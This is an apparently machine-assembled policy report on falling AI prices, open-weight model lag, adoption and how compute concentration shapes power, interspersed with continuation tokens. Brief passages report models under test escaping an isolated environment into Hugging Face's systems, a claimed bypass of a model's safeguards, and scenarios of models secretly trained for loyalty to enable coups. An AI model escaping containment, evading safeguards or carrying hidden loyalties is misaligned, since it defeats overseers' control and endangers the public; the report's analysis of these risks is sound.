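The average fall was 47 percent per quarter. After a year, the remaining cost is

(1 − 0.47)⁴ ≈ 0.079, or about one thirteenth

The cost of reaching a given score fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold a year on games. The decline was fastest just after a model first reached the score, at 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance before competitors catch up.

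Their best-known example comes from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. Scoring 75 percent cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a 725-fold drop. At the average rate, the cost would have fallen only about 47-fold in 18 months. The example follows a score that models had only just reached, when prices fall fastest, so it's a poor guide to what AI will cost in a few years. (Roodman and Bye call the earlier model o3, but the date they give is the release date of a smaller model, o3-mini.)

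According to the same research, AI has become cheaper about six times as fast as computing did between 1940 and 2001, and 54 times as fast as electricity did in the century up to 1973. If chips have improved at roughly their historical pace, most of the recent fall in AI prices must come from better models and software.

Roodman and Bye measure what customers pay, which can be less than what the service costs to provide because investors cover some developers' losses. These subsidies probably explain little of the fall in prices. A developer that starts selling at half its cost halves the price only once, while the measured price fell 13-fold every year. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was also only about 3 percent of its revenue.

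### Why other price measures fall more slowly

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much smaller decline of about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 59 percent. Zhu built a price index from list prices per token for models across the market, adjusted for capability as estimated from benchmark scores. Half of the decline came in February and September 2025, when cheap new models went on sale. The index did not fall between January and July 2026.

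The two results differ partly because Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model, while Zhu tracks the whole market. Suppose ten models are on sale and a new one matches the best of them at a tenth of the price. The lowest price for that performance falls by 90%, but the average price barely changes if the original ten keep their prices.

Zhu also could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen. This is a weak test of the 13-fold figure, as Zhu acknowledges, because the data cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a consultancy's blog post, also uses costs per task but finds that a given level of performance cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier.

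| Estimate | What it follows | Fall in a year |
|---|---|---|
| CatalystNeuro | Cost per task at a fixed level of performance | About 30-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a fixed score on five tests | 13-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of a fixed level of benchmark performance | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu | List price per token across the market, adjusted for capability | 1.7-fold |

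All four depend on benchmarks, which can mislead. Zhu checked nine benchmarks and found signs in six that newer models had seen the questions during training. A cheap model that has memorised the answers looks as capable as an expensive one, which would exaggerate the fall in price by an unknown amount.

The price of the cheapest model that matches last year's quality has fallen very quickly, but users who always want the best model have faced rising costs. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks was rising 3- to 18-fold a year.

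### How far open-weight models lag

OpenAI sold both the 30-cent answers and the 0.04-cent ones, so low prices can spread the use of AI without giving anyone else control of it. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open-weight models threaten the leading developers less than they appear to, because those developers keep cutting the cost of their own models.

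Still, users of an open-weight model have a copy that nobody can withdraw. Researchers measure how far such models trail closed ones by how long ago a closed model first reached the same score. The table combines results from Epoch AI, the UK AI Security Institute (as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds*, 2026), and yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026).

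| Measure | Lag behind closed models | Date of result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks | 4 months on average | May 2026 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined score | 3.4 months | June 2026 |
| Cybersecurity (UK AI Security Institute) | 4 to 7 months | August 2026 |
| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | About 7 months | September 2026 |
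| Cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about three months in October 2025, so the gap on its main index has widened slightly since then. A one-month difference means little, though, because the plausible ranges for the models' scores mostly overlap. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on that index, with a range of 148 to 159. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, with a range of 151 to 161.

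The true lag of open-weight models is probably longer than four months. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Open-weight developers may be tuning their models to the public tests, or the public questions may have leaked into their training data.

A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. On Epoch AI's furniture test, AI models' scores rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months. If scores rose steadily, a seven-month lag meant scoring about 36 percentage points lower.

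The lag is longer, up to a year, for models that run on a home computer. Epoch AI made that estimate in August 2025 using two exams (GPQA and MMLU), the Artificial Analysis index, and LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The estimate is more than a year old, and a lot has changed since.

Memory is the main obstacle to running the strongest open-weight models at home. Even compressed to four bits each, DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up about 336 gigabytes, while the best gaming graphics cards have around 32. People who want to use these models therefore usually rent a server or pay a cloud company to run them. They still depend on someone else's chips, but they can switch suppliers and keep the same model.

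### Who makes the open-weight models

Training an open-weight model can take relatively little compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. That is about 1/86 of Epoch's rough estimate for Grok 4, which came out six and a half months earlier and scored slightly lower on the index. On H100s running at 40 percent of full speed, the training run would take about 4 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $8 million, which many universities and medium-sized companies could afford.

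Few of them could also afford the experiments before the final run, or the researchers who do them. The main open-weight developers are substantial companies. Epoch AI puts annual AI revenue at about $1 billion each for Moonshot and DeepSeek, $1.8 billion for Z.ai and $2.4 billion for Alibaba.

These companies can also stop publishing their models. Alibaba released the parameters of a leading Qwen model in July 2025 but offered its spring 2026 model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, only through its own service. Meta published Llama 3 but has kept its later model, Muse Spark, closed. OpenAI, by contrast, published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, though that model was weaker than its best closed ones. If every developer stopped publishing, copies of older models would stay in circulation, but they would lag further behind with each new closed model.

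### Who uses AI

The widest count of users comes from Microsoft, which estimates how many people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product in a given quarter. According to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), the company starts from anonymised data on its customers' devices, then adjusts for each country's population, internet access, and mix of devices and operating systems. MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) reports that the September 2026 edition covers 147 economies. The second-quarter figures below come from two news reports, RYT9's summary in Thai (2026) and 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

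| Share of people aged 15–64 who used AI | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Global North (mostly rich countries) | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South (mostly poorer countries) | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| United Arab Emirates | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| South Korea | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | – | 33.0% |
| Japan | 22.5% | 24.7% |
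| Thailand | 12.4% | 13.4% |

The United States has about three quarters of the world's AI compute but ranks 21st in use. Norway, Ireland and France have very little compute, yet usage in each is close to 50 percent. People don't need AI data centres in their own country to become heavy users.

Both news reports say the gap between North and South is widening. It grew from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points, but use rose by 5.2 percent in the South and 4.7 percent in the North, so in relative terms the South is catching up very slowly. The South's rate is about 56 percent of the North's. Comin and Mestieri found similar relative use for personal computers and mobile phones, although they adjusted for income and estimated long-run levels.

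The South also has most of the world's AI users. The three averages imply that about a fifth of working-age people live in the North, which would put roughly two thirds of users in the South.

These estimates are least reliable for poor countries. Where Microsoft has too little data for a country, it uses the regional average, so several countries in sub-Saharan Africa have identical values, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). Coverage is also thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China. Microsoft counts only selected AI websites and apps, so it leaves out people who use AI only within other software.

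A count of users also does not measure how much each person uses AI. A student who asked one question in April and a programmer who ran agents all spring each count as one user. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that near-daily use had more than doubled. That increase would not change Microsoft's figure if the new near-daily users had already been using AI occasionally.

Anthropic's Economic Index comes closer to measuring how heavily people use AI, because it compares Claude use per person across countries and sorts conversations by task. Its September 2025 report found that a country with 1 percent higher income per person used Claude about 0.7 percent more per person. At that rate, a country with a tenth of another's income per person would use Claude about a fifth as much per person. The index covers only Claude, which isn't sold in China and is especially popular with programmers, so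 it can't show how much people use AI as a whole.

Price is only part of what holds back AI use in poor countries. A 13-fold fall in the price of a token does little for a clinic without reliable electricity. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak electricity supply, poor internet connections and a lack of skills and local data among the obstacles. It recommends "small AI", meaning cheap models for specific tasks in local languages, over attempts to build frontier models.

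### What extra computing buys

In 2023 a student and a bank could both use GPT-4, and the bank's extra money mostly bought more answers rather than better ones. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering and to work together, so using more compute on a problem can now produce a better result from the same model.

One way is to try many times. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and a program can recognise a correct answer, then the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

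P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a model solves a certain problem once in 1,000 attempts. The chance of at least one success is about 1 percent with 10 attempts, 63 percent with 1,000, and almost 100 percent with 10,000. The real gain is smaller because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Repeated attempts also require a reliable check, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests. Otherwise, somebody has to find a good answer among thousands of bad ones.

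Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, they did 880,000 hours of work, or about 100 agent-years. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with a colleague. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents needed a human idea as well as computing power.

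If an agent costs $5 an hour to run, which is only a guess, the work cost $4.4 million. OpenAI can easily afford that, and a large university might for a problem this famous, but a single mathematician can't. If the price falls 13-fold each year, the same work would cost about $340,000 after one year and $26,000 after two. But by then OpenAI could put 169 times as much work into a new problem for the same $4.4 million.

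Extra compute makes much less difference on ordinary tests. OpenAI's "Pro" models use more compute on each answer, yet GPT-5.5 Pro scores only about one point higher than GPT-5.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Eight points represent about four months of progress, so one point represents about two weeks. A large compute budget probably helps most on long, difficult problems whose answers a computer can check, including many in mathematics and software and some in the research that improves AI.

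There also isn't enough compute for everyone to work this way. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 60 million agents at once on Claude Fable 5, a leading model from Anthropic, or about one for every 90 to 180 working-age people. The same chips could run 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model.

Demand is rising faster than capacity. In June 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply three- to fourfold. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a newer estimate that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. When capacity is short, developers can raise prices or limit use, and they decide how much to keep for their own research.

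### Models that outsiders can't use

The table of open-weight models measures every lag from a closed model's release, but the developer had the closed model before then. OpenAI, for example, announced o3 in December 2024 and released it almost four months later. If developers typically finish a model three months before release, an open-weight model four months behind the public frontier is seven months behind the best model that exists.

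Outsiders can currently only guess how far AI companies' internal models are ahead of their public ones. Axios reported in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The report relies on what insiders told journalists, so it doesn't measure the gap in months or test scores.

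In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had written, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error. Any mathematician can build on the rest, but OpenAI chose the problems, and nobody outside the company can give the model a different one.

### When an older model is enough

Once a model can translate a letter well, a better one adds little for that task, and the price of the older model keeps falling. CatalystNeuro argues that a lot of useful work needs a good-enough model applied thousands of times, as when a researcher wants to read every paper on a topic. The comparison with the personal computer holds up well for these uses, because most owners never needed the fastest machine on sale.

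Older models can also be enough for harmful work. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, trails the best closed models in cybersecurity by six or seven months. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the model had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

The argument is weaker for jobs that no model yet does well. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that lead its index, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee. In such work, each improvement can make a new job possible, and anyone who waits half a year goes without it in the meantime. An older model can also be a handicap in competitive work, such as finding a software flaw before an attacker does.

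Customers' spending suggests that many want the newest models. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $105 billion a year, while the six leading Chinese developers, most of which publish open-weight models, earn about $11 billion from AI. This comparison understates the use of open-weight models, because anyone can run one without paying its developer. Some Western companies also avoid Chinese suppliers for reasons unrelated to quality.

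## Arguments and cases on who gains power

About a billion people use AI, but only a few companies can make the leading models. The best-known argument about how such an imbalance affects power comes from the English writer George Orwell. In *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945, he argued that expensive weapons favour despots and cheap ones favour ordinary people.

### Orwell's argument

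Orwell complained that newspapers had printed plenty of diagrams of protons and neutrons but had hardly asked how difficult the bomb was to manufacture. His argument has three premises:

1. People who have the dominant weapon of their time can rule, and people who lack it can't resist them.
2. Only strong states can have a weapon that is expensive or difficult to make, while ordinary people can get one that is cheap and simple.
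3. Making atomic bombs takes an industrial effort that only three or four countries can manage.

He concluded that two or three "monstrous super-states" would probably divide the world between them. None would be able to conquer the others, and their people would lose all power to revolt. He admitted that the rule had exceptions, and said a simple weapon helps the weak only as long as nothing can counter it.

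His predictions have a mixed record. The nuclear powers have avoided large wars with one another, as he expected. But most colonies became independent within thirty years of the essay, and Britain and the United States kept holding elections even though they had the bomb. The cost of weapons is at most one of several influences on how free people are.

The second premise fits AI badly, because a leading model is expensive to make but cheap to copy and use. Orwell's example of the breech-loading rifle is a more helpful comparison than the bomb. The rifle was more complex than a musket, which almost any workshop could make, and many of the people who fought with the rifle couldn't have made one. But it was still cheap and easy to smuggle, so Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans could fight for their independence. Manufacturers couldn't control the rifles after selling them.

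An open-weight model is like that rifle, but a closed model, which runs only on machines its developer controls, is more like a rifle that the manufacturer can monitor and disable remotely. Both may be cheap to use, so we can't tell from a low price who has power over whom.

Quantity also matters. One rebel with a rifle was roughly a match for one soldier with a rifle, but someone running a single copy of an open-weight model is no match for a company with enough chips to run a million copies.

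The first premise is the weakest when applied to AI. AI has military uses, but so far most of its influence has come through work, software, information and money. In those areas, power often means being able to refuse people something they need.

### Who can refuse what

| Who decides | What they can refuse | Who goes without | What limits the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer, such as Nvidia | New chips, or an early place in the queue | Cloud owners and governments | Rival chips; chips already sold keep working |
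| Chip factory, mainly TSMC | Manufacturing | Chip designers, including Nvidia | Samsung and Intel |
| Cloud owner, such as Microsoft | Computing time | Developers and other tenants | Rival clouds; contracts |
| Developer, such as Anthropic | A closed model, or certain uses of it | Users, and companies that build on the model | Rival developers; open-weight models |
| Government with authority over any of these companies | Any of the above | Anyone, at home or abroad | Courts, voters, and customers who go elsewhere |

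Refusing to supply chips works slowly because the buyer keeps the chips it already has, whereas a developer can switch off a model within hours.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier rules. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. In August, the US government agreed to grant licences in return for 15 percent of the revenue. But by then, Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

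Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leading American models despite the export controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint. The controls may still have slowed China, since nobody knows how many chips its companies would otherwise have bought.

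A cloud owner's refusal is easier to get around. In September 2025, Microsoft stopped providing some storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian had reported that Israeli military intelligence was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. According to the newspaper's sources, the intelligence unit planned to move the data to Amazon. Competition between cloud companies protects customers from losing service, but also makes it hard for any one company to stop a use it objects to.

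OpenAI's history with Microsoft shows how a developer can escape dependence on a rival. Microsoft competed with OpenAI to sell AI products, but was also its exclusive cloud provider until January 2025. Microsoft then kept only the right to match other providers' offers for new capacity, which it gave up in October 2025. OpenAI could bargain because Oracle and others wanted its business, but it also promised to keep buying from Microsoft.

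Small companies have less bargaining power. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models, giving the coding-tool start-up less than a week's notice. News reports had said that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and an Anthropic co-founder said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf could still get Claude through other suppliers, but on worse terms.

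*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* calls decisions like these private governance, because a company's contracts and technical choices can work like public rules. It considers the risk to people's rights greatest when the service is important, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can review them effectively. Windsurf's case meets the first condition and part of the second. A government's decision can also meet all four.

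### The order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't quickly sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, two policy analysts writing for Lawfare, the order was the first US export control applied to an AI model rather than to chips.

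The two sides' reasons are hard to check. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the government believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The company said it had seen a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, known software flaws, and that other public models could find them too. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). But the government did not publish it, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes, so the fullest account comes from Anthropic, which objected to it.

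On 26 June, the government exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos. Fable became available abroad again with tighter safeguards on 1 July, 19 days after the order. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that customers who reached the models through other companies' clouds had also lost access, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic.

The government had legal authority over Anthropic, so it didn't need to find or seize any chips. The order would have worked just as well if the company's chips had been spread over a hundred small sites in a dozen countries. The models could be withdrawn only because they were closed. Customers lost the best tools and had to repair their software, but they could still use Anthropic's older models and those of its competitors.

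The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) argues that the episode settled that the government, not companies, will decide which models are too dangerous. That seems premature, since Anthropic complied without challenging the order in court and the government relaxed it within weeks. CFR also notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so officials improvise with powers meant for other purposes. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that a government could use such restrictions as political leverage over the industry. Anthropic didn't dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a process set out in law, with clear and public rules.

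A developer has less power to refuse a government that can turn to another developer. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep its products out of defence work, and Anthropic went to court. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within days, which gave the government another supplier and weakened Anthropic's refusal.

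A government that uses its power over a technology can also drive customers away. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) says European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers, though it gives no figures for how many have left. *Sovereign by necessity?* gives satellite navigation as an example. The United States used to degrade the civilian GPS signal and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. It never cut off its allies, but the possibility that it could helped persuade Europe to pay for its own system, Galileo.

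### States that want their own compute

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, separate three ways in which a country can depend on others. It may have no AI data centres on its territory, it may have some that foreign companies own, or it may own them and still need foreign chips. They looked at where nine large cloud companies rented out AI chips and found only about thirty countries. American companies designed nearly all of those chips. The survey didn't cover national supercomputers or private clusters, so more than thirty countries have some AI compute, but many of those machines also use American chips.

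National AI projects often replace one kind of dependence with another. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites an index by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, in which about 70 percent of national AI projects have a foreign partner. Four fifths of those partners are American. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly committed about $148 billion to AI since early 2024 and has produced its own open-weight models, Falcon. But to get American chips, it accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China.

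Europe has had trouble getting started. In June 2025, the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its plan for AI "gigafactories", while OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, received its first chips. By December, Abilene was running about 100,000 chips. By June 2026, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, nobody had begun to build a gigafactory. The plan is for four or five sites of about 100,000 chips each, so together they would have fewer chips than the roughly 550,000 that *Sovereign by necessity?* gives for Colossus 2.

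Britain has committed £2 billion to the more modest goal of expanding public compute twentyfold by 2030. Its main machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, draws about 5 megawatts. If the whole £2 billion went on AI data centres, at Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, it would buy about 70 megawatts, or 6 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. That is enough to run models for public services and to test companies' models, but too little to train a leading one.

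*Sovereign by necessity?* therefore advises most countries to own enough compute to run models, not to train them. It estimates that machines for government and essential services would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A country could then keep an open-weight model in reserve in case it lost access to American ones.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the countries that host data centres will shape who controls AI and how people use it. A host can tax a data centre, inspect it or cut off its power. But the June order suggests that authority over the developer matters more, because British citizens would have lost Fable 5 even if Britain had hosted every chip that served them.

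### Ruling without many people's cooperation

The most serious warnings about concentration concern the power to rule. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue in the following steps:

1. To seize power illegally, a leader needs help from many people, such as soldiers, officials and engineers.
2. Those people can refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, a coup collapsed after troops failed to storm the Russian parliament building.
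3. AI systems may become able to do much of this work, and their operators could train them to obey.
4. Only a few people control the most capable systems.
5. A small group could therefore do what used to require thousands of willing helpers.

They describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could openly replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal only to them. Someone at a developer could secretly train a model to be loyal to them, and that loyalty could then spread to every organisation that used the model, including the armed forces. Or a small group could have sole access to AI with powerful abilities such as hacking or military planning.

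Epoch AI estimates that the chips shipped through 2027 can run 30 to 60 million Fable 5 agents at once. On that estimate, a developer with OpenAI's 11 percent share could run between 3 and 7 million, compared with about 1.3 million people on active duty in the American armed forces. But the agents can't physically occupy a parliament, so a coup would still need soldiers, or far more robots and drones than any country has now.

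Competition is one safeguard. If several developers have similar models, each can look for misuse by the others, and an army that buys from three suppliers is less exposed to a hidden loyalty in any one supplier's models. Competition works poorly as a safeguard when one developer has a hidden lead, and developers' unreleased models are ahead of their public ones by an unknown margin.

Law also affects who could seize power. A chief executive who tried to take over a country would face its police, its army and the utility that supplies the company's data centre. A head of government already commands the police and army and, as Anthropic found, can give orders to developers. A coup from inside the government is therefore the more plausible danger. Competition between companies offers little protection against such a coup if they all have to obey the government.

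*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose power without any conspiracy. States and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, soldiers, taxpayers and customers. If AI does more of the work, strikes and other refusals to cooperate become less effective. A company that keeps employing people may lose to one that doesn't, and a country that protects jobs may fall behind others. People could keep the right to vote even as the economy and the state depended on them less each year.

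This might happen through taxes. The American federal government gets more than four fifths of its revenue from individual income taxes and payroll taxes. If wages fell and AI companies' profits replaced them as the tax base, officials would have more reason to please a few companies than millions of workers. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that depend on oil revenue. But existing institutions can make a large difference. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it remained one.

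This argument depends much less on concentrated compute than the coup argument does. If ten thousand companies owned the chips, each would still have a reason to replace workers with cheaper machines. Wider ownership would give more people a share of the profits, but it wouldn't make employers need workers again.

The main reply is that people and organisations will change more slowly than AI's abilities improve. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, though they expect AI to transform society. They see a growing gap between tasks whose results a computer can check, where AI has advanced quickly, and open-ended work. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents wrote. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published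 by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The history of electricity supports them, since factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors.

Slow change is a good reply to the argument about gradual disempowerment, because it gives voters and legislatures time to act. It is a weaker reply to the argument about coups, because a commander who wants to replace reluctant subordinates with AI has to change only one organisation. Kapoor and colleagues want serious reforms to existing institutions and more effort to make society resilient to AI's harms.

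### Wealth and political influence

A more familiar argument does not depend on a new kind of AI. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that AI companies hope to capture the value of whole industries, including software, law and medicine. That would make the companies and their owners extremely rich. They could spend the money on elections and lobbying, and the politicians they supported could make rules that further enrich the companies and their owners.

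Schneier and Sanders give the example of Saline, a Michigan township of about 3,000 people. Local officials voted against a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued, and the township settled and let the project go ahead. Saline had legal authority over the land but much less money than the developers for a court case.

AI industry leaders also spend money on national politics. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with President Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). At $38 billion per gigawatt, $25 million would build less than one megawatt of data centre, so anyone who can afford a large cluster can easily afford political spending on a national scale. Brookings reports that industry leaders have put tens of millions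 of dollars into committees that try to shape AI policy, while employee groups that want stronger oversight have far smaller budgets.

In *AI's railroad to corruption*, Zuckerman compares the AI boom to American railway construction, which took 2.24 percent of GDP a year between 1870 and 1890. Railway owners could make land valuable or worthless by choosing where to put the tracks. They and other industrialists formed trusts that charged monopoly prices, and they bribed politicians to ignore it. Zuckerman cites an estimate that data centres will take 3.63 percent of American GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. If the estimate is right, he says, AI would be the largest investor bet in history, although British railway investment reached a higher share of GDP in its peak year.

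Rivalry between the companies somewhat limits their influence. In a New York congressional primary in 2026, committees linked to Anthropic and OpenAI spent millions of dollars on opposite sides of a debate about AI safety. Schneier and Sanders dismiss the spending as marketing, because both companies benefit if people believe their products are dangerously powerful. They offer no direct evidence of that motive, and the two sides did want different laws. But rivalry doesn't limit the companies' influence on questions where they agree, such as whether to tax AI computation.

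Voters can also win against better-funded opponents, as they did in nearly all of the local votes on data centres in 2026. Zuckerman's example ended in reform only after decades, with the secret ballot and newspaper investigations of corruption. His comparison shows that concentrated wealth can corrupt a democracy for a long time without destroying it.

### Concentration as an aid to governance

The opposing view is that large, expensive clusters make AI easier to govern. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the case in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that compute has four properties that data and algorithms lack:

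- **Detectable.** A large cluster needs a great deal of power and cooling, which is why Epoch AI can count fans in satellite photographs.
- **Excludable.** A supplier can keep a chip from someone, whereas an idea spreads as soon as somebody publishes it.
- **Quantifiable.** Officials can count chips and operations, and can write rules that apply above a certain number.
- **Concentrated in supply.** Very few companies can design or make the chips, so a government has only a few to deal with.

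These properties would let a government find out who is training large models, direct chips towards beneficial uses, and enforce limits on dangerous ones. These measures would not work if anyone could train a leading model in a garage. Sastry and colleagues also warned that such controls could themselves concentrate power and invade privacy, and suggested exempting small-scale computing.

A rule based on the size of a training run can miss capable models. In January 2025, the United States issued a rule controlling exports of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but withdrew it in May before its main parts took effect. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a seventeenth of that number of operations, yet the model narrowly outscored Grok 4. The rule would have exempted Kimi K2.5 anyway because it is an open-weight model. Training across several sites could also make a large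 run harder to detect, though a company with many sites still has to buy the chips.

Inspectors also can't tell from outside what a model is doing. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing with reduced safeguards had escaped what it believed was an isolated environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. *Sovereign by necessity?* points out that rules about public release wouldn't have prevented the escape, because it happened during internal testing.

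The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a partial test of the case for concentration. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. They also promised to work to stop their AI tools from hacking other systems. Trump called the one-page agreement "morally binding", and it contains no penalties.

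Having so few leading companies made the agreement easier to reach, since their representatives could fit around one table. The five signatories that develop models used about 38 percent of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025. But Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which own many of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic rent, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer. The companies made promises about their models but did not agree to anything that would let the government measure or withhold compute. So the accord shows that a government can easily gather a few companies, but it doesn't test the other advantages that Sastry and colleagues described.

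Trump said he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times. The case for governing AI through a few large companies will be much stronger if the outside evaluators publish their findings and a company changes its plans as a result.

A small group can also make its rules in private. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let federal officials examine new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). An executive order in June set up a voluntary framework for these reviews, but the government kept the framework confidential. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish it. Concentration may make AI companies easier for officials to watch, but the public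 can't judge the officials' decisions without knowing the rules.

### Remedies and what each would change

| Remedy | What it spreads out | What stays concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Public compute | Some ownership, and use by researchers and public services | Most chips, and the training of leading models |
| Competition law | Ownership of companies, or control over separate parts of the business | Location; possibly the number of large clusters |
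| Access rules | Use, on more predictable terms | Ownership and location |
| Open weights | Control of finished models | The compute to train new models and run many copies |
| Taxes on AI computation | Some of the wealth | Control of models and chips |

Public compute is most useful where a modest amount makes a large difference. A university with a few thousand chips can check a developer's safety claims without asking the developer for access. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* considers this independence more important than matching the companies' capacity. But a publicly owned cluster also adds to the computing power the government controls, so it does little to prevent the coup Davidson and colleagues fear unless courts or legislators can see how officials use it.

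Competition authorities could make cloud companies separate their data centres from their model businesses. This would end the conflict that arises when a developer rents from a rival, but the separated cloud company might still own all the same chips. Similarly, a 1935 law broke up America's national electricity holding companies, but most households still had only one local supplier. Authorities could also make it easier for customers to move their data and software between clouds, which would weaken any one owner's power to refuse service.

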